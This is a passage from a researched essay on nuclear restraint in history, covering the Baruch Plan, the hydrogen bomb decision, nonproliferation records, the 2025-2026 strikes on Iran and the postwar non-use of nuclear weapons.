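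A panel of four physicists, Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, considered Franck's proposal to demonstrate the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could think of no demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war", but they wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, also rejected a demonstration. Stimson explains that the bomb might have failed to explode in front of its audience, that the United States had few to spare, and that only a great shock would make Japan's leaders surrender.

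The objectors argued about using the bomb, and none asked the government to stop making it. They had to weigh a diplomatic benefit that might come years later against a chance to end the war within weeks. The government also had little to fear from Japan, which had no atomic bomb to retaliate with. The episode gives even less reason to expect restraint than the pessimists' argument does, because the United States finished and used the bomb after Germany, the rival it had feared, was no longer a threat.

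### International control in 1946

Officials were considering sharing control before the bomb existed. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They thought only international agreements could then prevent secret research and surprise attacks, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

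In January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out safeguards. Its conclusions, the U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the committee's expert advisers. The report proposed having a United Nations Atomic Development Authority own and run all mining, refining and production of fissionable material, rather than relying on inspectors to police atomic plants that nations owned (AI Safety Fundamentals, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*). The authority would also supply fuel to national power stations and inspect them.

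International ownership was an answer to the dual-use problem. An inspector who finds a national uranium plant has to judge what its owner means to do with it. If no nation may own a uranium plant, finding a national one proves a breach. But every country would have had to open its territory to a search for uranium and let foreigners run a major industry there.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, started from the premise that terror of weapons "has never stopped man from employing them". He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the control system was working.

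Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first and control afterwards. A treaty would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and "provide for destruction of existing stores", according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946). The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and give up its own project while the United States still held the only bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making some. The UN commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and international control could not work without Soviet participation. On 24 October 1949, the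 six powers in the talks were still reporting on their consultations (United Nations, 1949).

A better offer might have succeeded. The best evidence is that radical plans for control won wide support, even from sceptics, according to a study excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals. The study finds that muddled policymaking, secrecy and security fears undermined that support. Such an offer might have left the veto intact, or traded bombs for controls in stages.

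The stronger evidence suggests that probably no offer Congress would have accepted could have stopped the Soviet programme in 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. American leaders had doubts too. According to Atomic Archive, the Interim Committee had concluded in May 1945 that the United States should try to keep its superiority in case relations worsened. A state that lacks a weapon has good reason to distrust a plan that requires it to stop developing one while its rival keeps some.

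### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

That obstacle did not exist for the hydrogen bomb, which neither side had in 1949. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a larger explosion, so only the need to deliver the weapon limits its power.

After the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. It put the chance of success within five years at better than even and warned that only a test explosion could show whether a design worked. All eight members present opposed the effort.

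They proposed restraint on only one weapon, and they counted on a growing stock of other nuclear weapons to make that restraint safe. The same report called for more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and a review of how to produce more fissionable material. It also "strongly" favoured tests of boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment and wrote that the bomb "should never be produced" because it might become a weapon of genocide. To the objection that the Soviet Union might build one, they replied that an American project would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, American atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

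Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote separately that the president should call the bomb wrong on ethical grounds and invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could very probably detect the test that a country breaking the pledge would need, even without inspectors. According to the committee's summary, this minority made American restraint conditional on the Soviet response. The annex that Fermi and Rabi signed is less clear on this point, since it condemns the programme outright and proposes the pledge "at the same time".

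The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's five members split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb, according to its *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). All five accepted that Soviet scientists could probably develop the weapon about as fast as Americans could, that the United States could probably detect the first Soviet test, and that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might add little to the area American forces could destroy. The majority consisted of Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, and two colleagues. One of them, Henry Smyth, pointed out that the president could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean replied that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and unsettle America's allies. Dean and Lewis Strauss proposed secretly approaching Moscow about controls on all weapons of mass destruction and,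 if that failed, building the bomb.

The physicist Edward Teller had long led the bomb's supporters, who thought that forgoing it meant accepting second-rank status at best and surrender at worst. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs had argued for building it in November. In January the Joint Chiefs also answered the moral objection, saying it was folly to argue that one weapon was more immoral than another, since war itself was immoral.

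Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who had worked on the question, later said that Truman asked his advisers at the deciding meeting whether the Russians could build one, and that when they said yes, he replied that there was no choice.

Truman asked about the weakest point in the opponents' case. They had already granted that the Soviet Union could build the bomb, and argued only that a Soviet monopoly would not matter much. A committee of distinguished scientists had unanimously advised him against a crash programme, and most of the atomic energy commissioners agreed. Fear of a rival still prevailed, which is strong evidence that such fear can defeat unilateral restraint even when nobody has seen the rival's programme.

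### Would waiting have been dangerous?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the opponents had been right about the risk. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he compared what happened with two hypothetical worlds in which Truman took the opponents' advice and the Soviet Union went ahead anyway. The dates are for the first test of a true hydrogen bomb, in which a small fission explosion sets off a fusion explosion of almost any size.

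| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Both alternatives depend on a Soviet test of August 1953. That device burned some fusion fuel and yielded a few hundred kilotons, but its design could not be scaled up without limit. York assumes that the test would have alarmed Washington into starting a crash programme. With better computers and the results of the booster tests, American scientists would then have needed no more than the 33 months they actually took after Truman's decision to test a design without that limit. At worst, they would have tested one five months after the Soviet Union did. A country needs several years to turn a prototype into a large stock of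 weapons, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce them. In the meantime, it would have had its atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton one that it tested in 1952.

Later evidence about the Soviet programme supports York's assumption that it would have continued. A group under the physicist Igor Tamm was working on a hydrogen bomb by the summer of 1948, and one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, soon proposed the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. The Soviet government ordered full development in February 1950, less than a month after Truman's announcement, which may have hastened the order but did not start the work. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have continued either way. The majority's hope of setting an example therefore looks misplaced.

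The Soviet dates give less support to York's most probable alternative. He expected a Soviet delay of two or three years because the American test of 1952, called Mike, had shown that a better design existed, and its fallout might have given clues to that design. Soviet weapons scientists have denied learning anything useful from the fallout. They reached their own version of the American design in the spring of 1954, and by then they already knew that the layered bomb had a limit. Mike may still have spurred them on, but nobody can say by how much, so York's worst plausible case is safer to argue from.

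Even that case depends on luck in the American programme. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the key idea in 1951, while colleagues were finishing calculations for a fusion test that the government had planned in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Without that test, the idea might have come later than York supposes. York also considers only the military balance, while Dean had worried about the confidence of allies, which a Soviet lead of even five months might have shaken. York argues persuasively that waiting would not have exposed the United States to defeat, but Truman could not have known the dates York relies on.

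### The test ban that nobody offered

York's alternatives and Truman's decision don't show what would have happened if the United States had proposed that neither side test hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi suggested a similar pledge, and Bush urged a ban on such tests in 1952, before the Mike test, but the government never proposed either idea to Moscow.

A test ban had the advantage over the Baruch Plan of needing no inspectors. The advisory committee had found that nobody could be confident a hydrogen bomb would work without exploding one, and the commissioners expected to detect a Soviet explosion. A country that cheated would therefore reveal itself years before it had many of the weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the other side would learn of the breach in time to respond, without exposing any secrets of its own.

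The ban would still have had problems. Either side could have done everything short of a test, then broken the ban with a head start. The negotiators would also have had to decide how to distinguish a boosted bomb from a hydrogen bomb. The advisory committee itself wanted to test boosted bombs, and the Soviet device of 1953 fell somewhere between the two types. A limit on the size of explosions might have been easier to agree on and to check.

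Stalin might well have refused, or signed and prepared to cheat. But the United States would have lost little by asking, since Dean and Strauss, who favoured building the bomb, were willing to approach Moscow first. York thought the best hope was to delay the bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, because both took arms limits more seriously than their predecessors. He put the odds of success well below even.

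## Why do only nine states have nuclear weapons?

President Kennedy warned at a press conference in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired and kept them, bringing the total to nine.

Kennedy's Defense Department had given a lower figure. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud connects the warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara named eight states that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He said more might follow as the cost fell. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India and South Africa built it later, and the other four never did. The department had also foreseen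 reasons states might hold back, including cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure (Knox and Squassoni 2021).

Most forecasters gave such reasons little weight because they assumed that the only barrier was technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was able to. Canada was arguably already an exception, and many more countries have since been able to make them but have not done so.

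### How many states tried

Philipp Bleek's country-by-country record, *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), counts 31 states known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear states and South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. The summary on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center says that 17 states launched a programme. The summary from Bleek's own institute at Middlebury says 16, a figure that Gudbergsdottir, who announced the paper for Middlebury, attributes to its introduction. The discrepancy makes little difference to the rates.

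| | If 17 launched | If 16 launched |
|---|---|---|
| Explored, then launched a programme | 55% | 52% |
| Launched, then acquired weapons | 59% | 63% |
| Explored, then acquired weapons | 32% | 32% |

People who think restraint is common cite the bottom row, in which two-thirds of the states that considered the bomb ended up without it. Pessimists prefer the middle row because it covers only governments that really tried to build one, and about six in ten of those succeeded. Both readings are correct, since the rows cover different groups of states. Nuclear restraint has mostly meant not starting a programme, as 14 or 15 of the 21 states that dropped out did so before launching one.

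Each rate also has a weakness, since the lower one counts a brief official study as a serious temptation and the higher one combines very different periods. Seven states had exploded or built a nuclear device by the end of 1974. Only three more have done so in the half-century since, while Iraq, Libya and Syria tried and failed.

The counts are evidence mainly about middling powers in a world that already had nuclear weapons, so neither rate gives the chance that a state will leave a decisive weapon unbuilt. After 1949 no newcomer could hope for a monopoly. A Swedish bomb, for example, might have deterred a Soviet invasion, but it would not have settled a rivalry with the Soviet Union in Sweden's favour. The two states that could hope for a decisive lead, the United States and the Soviet Union, both built the bomb as fast as they could. Robichaud puts their combined arsenals at 57,000 weapons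 at the end of the Cold War.

### States that could build a bomb but have not

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity to make nuclear weapons without having made them. The hardest part of making one is usually producing the explosive material. A state can enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope U-235 from under 1% to about 90%, or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, and that only ten of them acquired arsenals. Bleek's count of countries that showed interest in nuclear weapons is also 31, but the match is a coincidence.

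The count of twenty-one countries that could have built the bomb but did not is somewhat generous, which weakens it as an answer to Healey. The underlying data (*nl_1.2_df*) cover every known enrichment and reprocessing facility, including laboratory-scale sites such as one in Algeria. A country with only a small laboratory would still need years of work to build a bomb.

Latency can also give states a reason to stop a weapons programme. A statistical study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that latency makes states more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb, but also more likely to abandon a programme, because they could restart it cheaply. Japan, which has tonnes of separated plutonium and no bomb, is the usual example. Some restraint is therefore a hedge, and might end if the conditions that made it acceptable change.

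### Protection and pressure from allies

A state with a nuclear-armed protector gains less from building its own bomb, and may lose the protector if it does. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the deal that brought it into NATO. American troops and warheads stayed in the country. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, after years of hesitation.

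South Korea came closer to building a nuclear weapon. President Park Chung-hee started a secret programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the deal would endanger South Korea's whole relationship with the United States, including American military support, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

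Taiwan began its own weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The United States made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988, when the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA, fled to America. Washington had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan by then, but it still had a good deal of leverage because Taiwan bought its arms and reactor fuel from the United States.

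Protection alone does not explain these outcomes, because Britain and France were also American allies and built the bomb. The difference seems to be that South Korea and Taiwan depended too heavily on American support to risk losing it, while Britain and France were stronger and started earlier. Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues note in *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) that Washington has sometimes threatened to reduce its commitments to an ally considering the bomb and sometimes offered to increase them. They also think Italy and Japan used their nuclear programmes partly to bargain for such commitments. Some of the states that Bleek counts as having explored a weapon may therefore have wanted American protection more than the bomb.

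The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. In an earlier model than the one described above, Coe and Vaynman attribute much of the treaty's success to this tacit cooperation between the superpowers. But the treaty outlasted the Cold War. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined after the Cold War ended.

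### Sweden's choice

Sweden had the industry and the motive to build a bomb, and no formal ally that could use threats to stop it. Its scientists began work soon after Hiroshima, and by the late 1950s the armed forces wanted nuclear weapons for use against a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. The government avoided a split by postponing the decision. Meanwhile, it allowed research on protection against nuclear weapons, which also taught its scientists a good deal about making them.

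During the 1960s the Swedish military lost interest in nuclear weapons. Officers realised that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and they doubted that a small arsenal would be much use. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons research over the next few years.

Sweden is a good example of a state choosing restraint at home, but moral objection was only part of the reason. Delaying the decision gave opponents time to organise and the generals time to calculate the cost. Swedish planners also expected that the United States might come to their aid in a war, and without that expectation the debate could have ended differently.

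### Controls on suppliers

India's test in 1974 showed that civilian help could lead to a bomb. India had made the plutonium in a Canadian reactor using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by agreeing on a list of equipment to sell only under international inspection. They also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary rules for sensitive exports.

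These controls made France's sale of reprocessing plants much harder to defend, and it withdrew from a deal with Pakistan in 1978. Pakistan still built the bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked in the Netherlands, brought home designs for enrichment centrifuges, and Pakistan bought the parts from companies in several countries. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

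Supplier controls make a bomb more expensive and slower to build, but a determined state can still finish one. The delay can matter a great deal if it gives an ally or a rival time to intervene. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had bought much of what it needed but had not made it work.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six by 1989 and was working on a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed soon after taking office that year, and technicians dismantled the bombs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal the arsenal until 1993.

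South Africa's government had built its bombs mainly out of fear of Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. It planned to use them to draw in Western governments rather than to win a war. If an invasion threatened, it would reveal the bombs, first privately and then openly. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so the threat had largely gone. Dismantling the bombs also helped South Africa escape its diplomatic isolation. Some observers suspect that white leaders also wanted to keep the weapons from a black-majority government.

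All these motives favored disarmament in 1989, and nobody can say how much each one mattered. The case shows that a state can give up working nuclear weapons, but it is poor evidence that a state would do so while it still felt threatened.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine are weaker examples because Moscow had kept control of the launch systems for the Soviet weapons left on their soil. They gave up those weapons in the 1990s in return for economic help and security assurances. Russia, one of the countries that gave Ukraine those assurances, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Other governments may now demand more before giving up nuclear weapons.

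### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty work?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep their arsenals while they negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty now has about 190 members, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

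CSIS finds that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But critics say the treaty selects for states that do not want the bomb and does not constrain them. Those states had every reason to join, so the record could look just as good if the treaty had no effect.

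Simple comparisons cannot settle how much the NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types of member. Some governments never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and were then hindered by inspections and the risk of sanctions. In a few countries, one government joined and a later one regretted it. These types look alike from outside because a government that wants the bomb pretends it does not.

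Countries with little interest in nuclear weapons may be more likely to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link. They used several characteristics of each country in each year to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. Non-members had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

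The method adjusts for the differences that Fuhrmann and Lupu could measure, but not for a secret wish for the bomb. They reply that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The treaty therefore probably reduced proliferation, though the true effect may well be smaller than sixfold.

Inspections offer a plausible way for the treaty to have had this effect. The treaty has no enforcement powers, but inspectors can alert governments that are able to punish a breach, and expelling the inspectors also serves as a warning. The system failed badly in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, when the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked sites that governments declared. Since 1997 the agency has offered an additional agreement that makes it easier to look for undeclared sites, and about 140 states have accepted it.

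The statistical study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the treaty and its associated rules discourage states from starting a programme but make those that already have one less likely to give it up. A plausible reason is that only the most determined governments start a programme despite the rules. This fits Bleek's counts, in which most of the states that stopped did so early.

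### Bombing a weapons programme

Force is the remaining method, and its results depend on what the attacker can destroy. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would make plutonium for a bomb. The attack closed that route, but it probably strengthened Saddam Hussein's determination to find another, and Iraq turned to a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium.

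In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor at Al-Kibar in Syria that the IAEA had largely missed. Syria did not retaliate, and it is not known to have started again before civil war broke out in 2011. It had apparently relied on this one reactor and on North Korean help, so it had little left to rebuild with.

Iran was a much harder target, because it already knew how to enrich uranium and had spread the work over several sites. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited enrichment to 3.67%, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted unusually thorough inspections. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Bunn (2026) explains in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities* that the withdrawal freed Iran to make highly enriched uranium and develop better centrifuges. By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a level at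 which most of the work of reaching the 90% used in bombs is already done.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* found no American or Israeli intelligence from the preceding days suggesting that Iran was moving towards building a weapon. Inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and reported no diversion of nuclear material. Iran's nuclear latency, meaning its capacity to build a bomb it had not built, alarmed its enemies but did not deter them. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states are less likely to be targets in military disputes. The attacks on Iran do not disprove that general pattern, but they show that stopping just short of a bomb can be dangerous.

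The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. The time gained is uncertain. According to Middle East Eye (2026), citing a Reuters report, American intelligence agencies had thought Iran would need three to six months to make a bomb, and raised that to nine months to a year after the strikes. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. More than two months later, the estimate had not changed.

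One reason is that the new campaign did not concentrate on nuclear sites. *Arab News' US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* quotes Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, who thought the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, judged the damage more severe, finding that the strikes had wrecked important facilities and killed people central to the weapons effort (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). Losing experts could slow the work of turning nuclear material into a bomb, but outsiders cannot easily tell by how much.

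These estimates measure how long Iran would take to build a bomb, counting from its decision to build one rather than from the date of the estimate. More than a year after June 2025, no Iranian bomb is publicly known. This could mean that the damage was worse than the agencies thought, or that Iran's leaders have still not ordered a weapon.

Because of the attacks, the outside world also lost much of its knowledge of the programme. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation a few days later. An agreement reached in Cairo that September would have set up procedures for their return, but Iran cancelled it in November, according to the IAEA report reproduced by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). By November 2026 the agency had been unable to account for the enriched uranium for about 18 months. Its only inspections in the latest quarter were at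 the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the agency the day before the first attack. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By October, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, had seen no sign that Iran was repairing the sites that were bombed, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war ends for good and the United States meets its conditions.

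So far, the attacks appear to have delayed Iran's ability to make a bomb by several months, possibly longer. But they also removed the inspectors best placed to notice if Iran started building one. They may also have given Iran a stronger reason to build one, as a commentary carried by ArcaMax argues. The 2015 agreement had left Iran with far less enriched uranium and the IAEA with far more information, though some of its limits would have expired over time.

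### The treaty in late 2026

Iran remains a member of the treaty, which allows a state to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Lawmakers have drafted bills to withdraw and say they could pass one quickly. The foreign ministry says the leadership has not decided to withdraw, according to a November report by Vesti Kavkaza. In October, Iran was also considering a Russian offer to take its uranium enriched to 60%, as Zee News reports in *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* Leaving the treaty would end Iran's legal duty not to build a bomb, though it would not prove that Iran had chosen to build one.

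The war also overlapped with the dates set for the treaty's 2026 review conference, from 27 April to 22 May in New York. Members failed to agree on a final document at the two previous conferences, in 2015 and 2022, but they stayed in the treaty. A conference's outcome is therefore a poor guide to whether they will keep their promises.

The choices of America's allies may matter more. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said in January 2023 that the country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew, and most South Koreans have regularly favoured the idea in polls. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Germany's Friedrich Merz proposed talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection. The allies are asking whether the United States would still defend them, the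 same doubt that led Park to start his programme in the 1970s.

More states may acquire nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly, without wanting a bomb. An enrichment plant built to protect a country's fuel supply would also shorten the time it needs to make a weapon. Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and American law will ban imports of its enriched uranium from 2028. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, countries are considering enrichment plants of their own in case supplies fail. In late 2025 the United States agreed to support a process that could lead to South Korea enriching uranium for civilian use.

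Public debate is still a long way from a weapons programme. Forecasters have predicted waves of new nuclear states before, including after India's test, when the CIA listed ten candidates. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, argued that such predictions often ignore research on why states gave up the bomb. That research gives reason to expect allies to hold back as long as American protection remains credible. If that protection loses credibility, the experience of South Korea and West Germany gives much less reason to expect restraint.

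## Why has no nuclear weapon been used in war since 1945?

Countries have built about 125,000 nuclear warheads, but nobody has exploded one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Many American officials of the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to be used again. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them" (quoted in Tannenwald 2005, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*).

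The last step in the pessimists' argument is that states will use the decisive weapons they build. The main evidence against this is that states have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. How strong that evidence is depends on why leaders held back.

### Four explanations

Deterrence is the simplest explanation. If fear of retaliation is the only reason for restraint, a nuclear state can be expected to hold back against enemies that can retaliate, and to use its weapons against enemies that can't whenever doing so would help.

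The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo has also restrained governments from using nuclear weapons. She defines it as a de facto prohibition on using them first, and says it consists of beliefs about nuclear use, not merely the absence of use. The American government resisted the taboo for years because it wanted to be free to rely on nuclear weapons. Protest movements, the United Nations and states without the bomb did much to create it. The stalemate between the superpowers contributed only from the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed. Tannenwald therefore doubts that the interests of powerful states can explain the taboo.

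In a 2009 book, T. V. Paul describes a weaker restraint that he calls a tradition of non-use. Leaders worry that using the bomb would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. Each year without use makes these consequences worse, but a government could still accept them if the stakes were high enough.

The last explanation is luck. On some occasions a false alarm or a frightened officer might have started a nuclear war, but by chance none did.

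| Explanation | What to expect when the enemy cannot retaliate |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Leaders use the bomb if it would help them win |
| Taboo | Leaders hold back even if it would help, and find the idea repugnant |
| Tradition | Leaders discuss the option, count the political cost and usually decline |
| Luck | No reliable restraint, and some narrow escapes |

A more mundane alternative to all four explanations is that the bomb was seldom much use on the battlefield. Three American wars help to distinguish between these explanations because retaliation was less of a danger in them.

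### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

In late November 1950 Chinese troops drove American forces back down the Korean peninsula. China had no atomic bombs and its Soviet ally had only a handful, while the United States had about 300. President Truman told reporters on 30 November that using the bomb was under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to argue against it.

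American planners had already found military reasons for caution about using atomic bombs in Korea. State Department and Army officials thought that enemy troops would rarely gather in groups large enough to justify an atomic bomb, and that using one might bring the Soviet Union into the war. In the autumn of 1951, American bombers flew mock atomic raids over North Korea, which confirmed that commanders could seldom find large groups of troops in time.

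John Emmerson, a State Department specialist on Asia, raised a separate, political objection in November 1950. He wrote that world opinion would treat an atomic attack quite differently from an equally destructive conventional one, and that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Paul's account predicts this reasoning, since it concerns what others would think of the United States.

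Truman himself objected to the bomb on moral grounds. Shortly before leaving office in January 1953, he wrote to a member of the Atomic Energy Commission that it was "far worse than gas and biological warfare" because it murdered civilians wholesale. He had ordered its use in 1945, so he either came to this belief later or overrode it then.

President Eisenhower showed much less sign of sharing it. In February 1953 he suggested that the area around Kaesong, in Korea, would make a good target for a tactical atomic weapon. The minutes of a meeting on 31 March record that he and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Evidently both men thought other people felt a real taboo, but they did not share it. In May the National Security Council approved plans that included atomic strikes if the United States had to widen the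 war. The armistice came in July, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out those plans.

North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, though by 1966 both the Soviet Union and China did. That year four scientists, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, examined whether tactical nuclear weapons would help the United States in Vietnam. They belonged to JASON, a group of academics who advise the Defense Department. They estimated that replacing the bombing campaign against the North's supply routes would take roughly 3,000 nuclear weapons a year, and found that blowing down forests would block trails only until the enemy cleared them.

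The physicists also found that the United States had more to lose than its enemy. American forces depended on a few large bases and ports, which guerrillas could wreck if the Soviet Union or China gave them nuclear weapons. An enemy's suppliers could thus deter nuclear use even if the enemy had no nuclear weapons itself. The report leaves out ethics, but some of the physicists had opposed nuclear use from the start and thought military arguments were more likely to persuade the Pentagon. The absence of moral language in a government document is therefore weak evidence that its writers had no moral motive.

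General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, was less reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In early 1968, with the base at Khe Sanh under siege, he began planning to move some to South Vietnam. President Johnson heard of the plan in February and stopped it, fearing that China might enter the war as it had in Korea. Westmoreland later wrote that few civilians lived near Khe Sanh and that a few small nuclear weapons might have sent Hanoi a useful message. In a taped White House conversation in April 1972, President Nixon raised the idea of using nuclear weapons with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, who told him it would be too much. The United States nevertheless accepted defeat in Vietnam without using them.

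Iraq in 1991 comes closest to being an enemy that could not retaliate in kind, because it had no nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was not going to defend it. At Defense Secretary Dick Cheney's request, General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. Powell wrote in his memoirs that the results unnerved him, because seriously damaging even one armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small weapons. President Bush decided before the fighting began not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, but Secretary of State James Baker deliberately let the Iraqis think otherwise.

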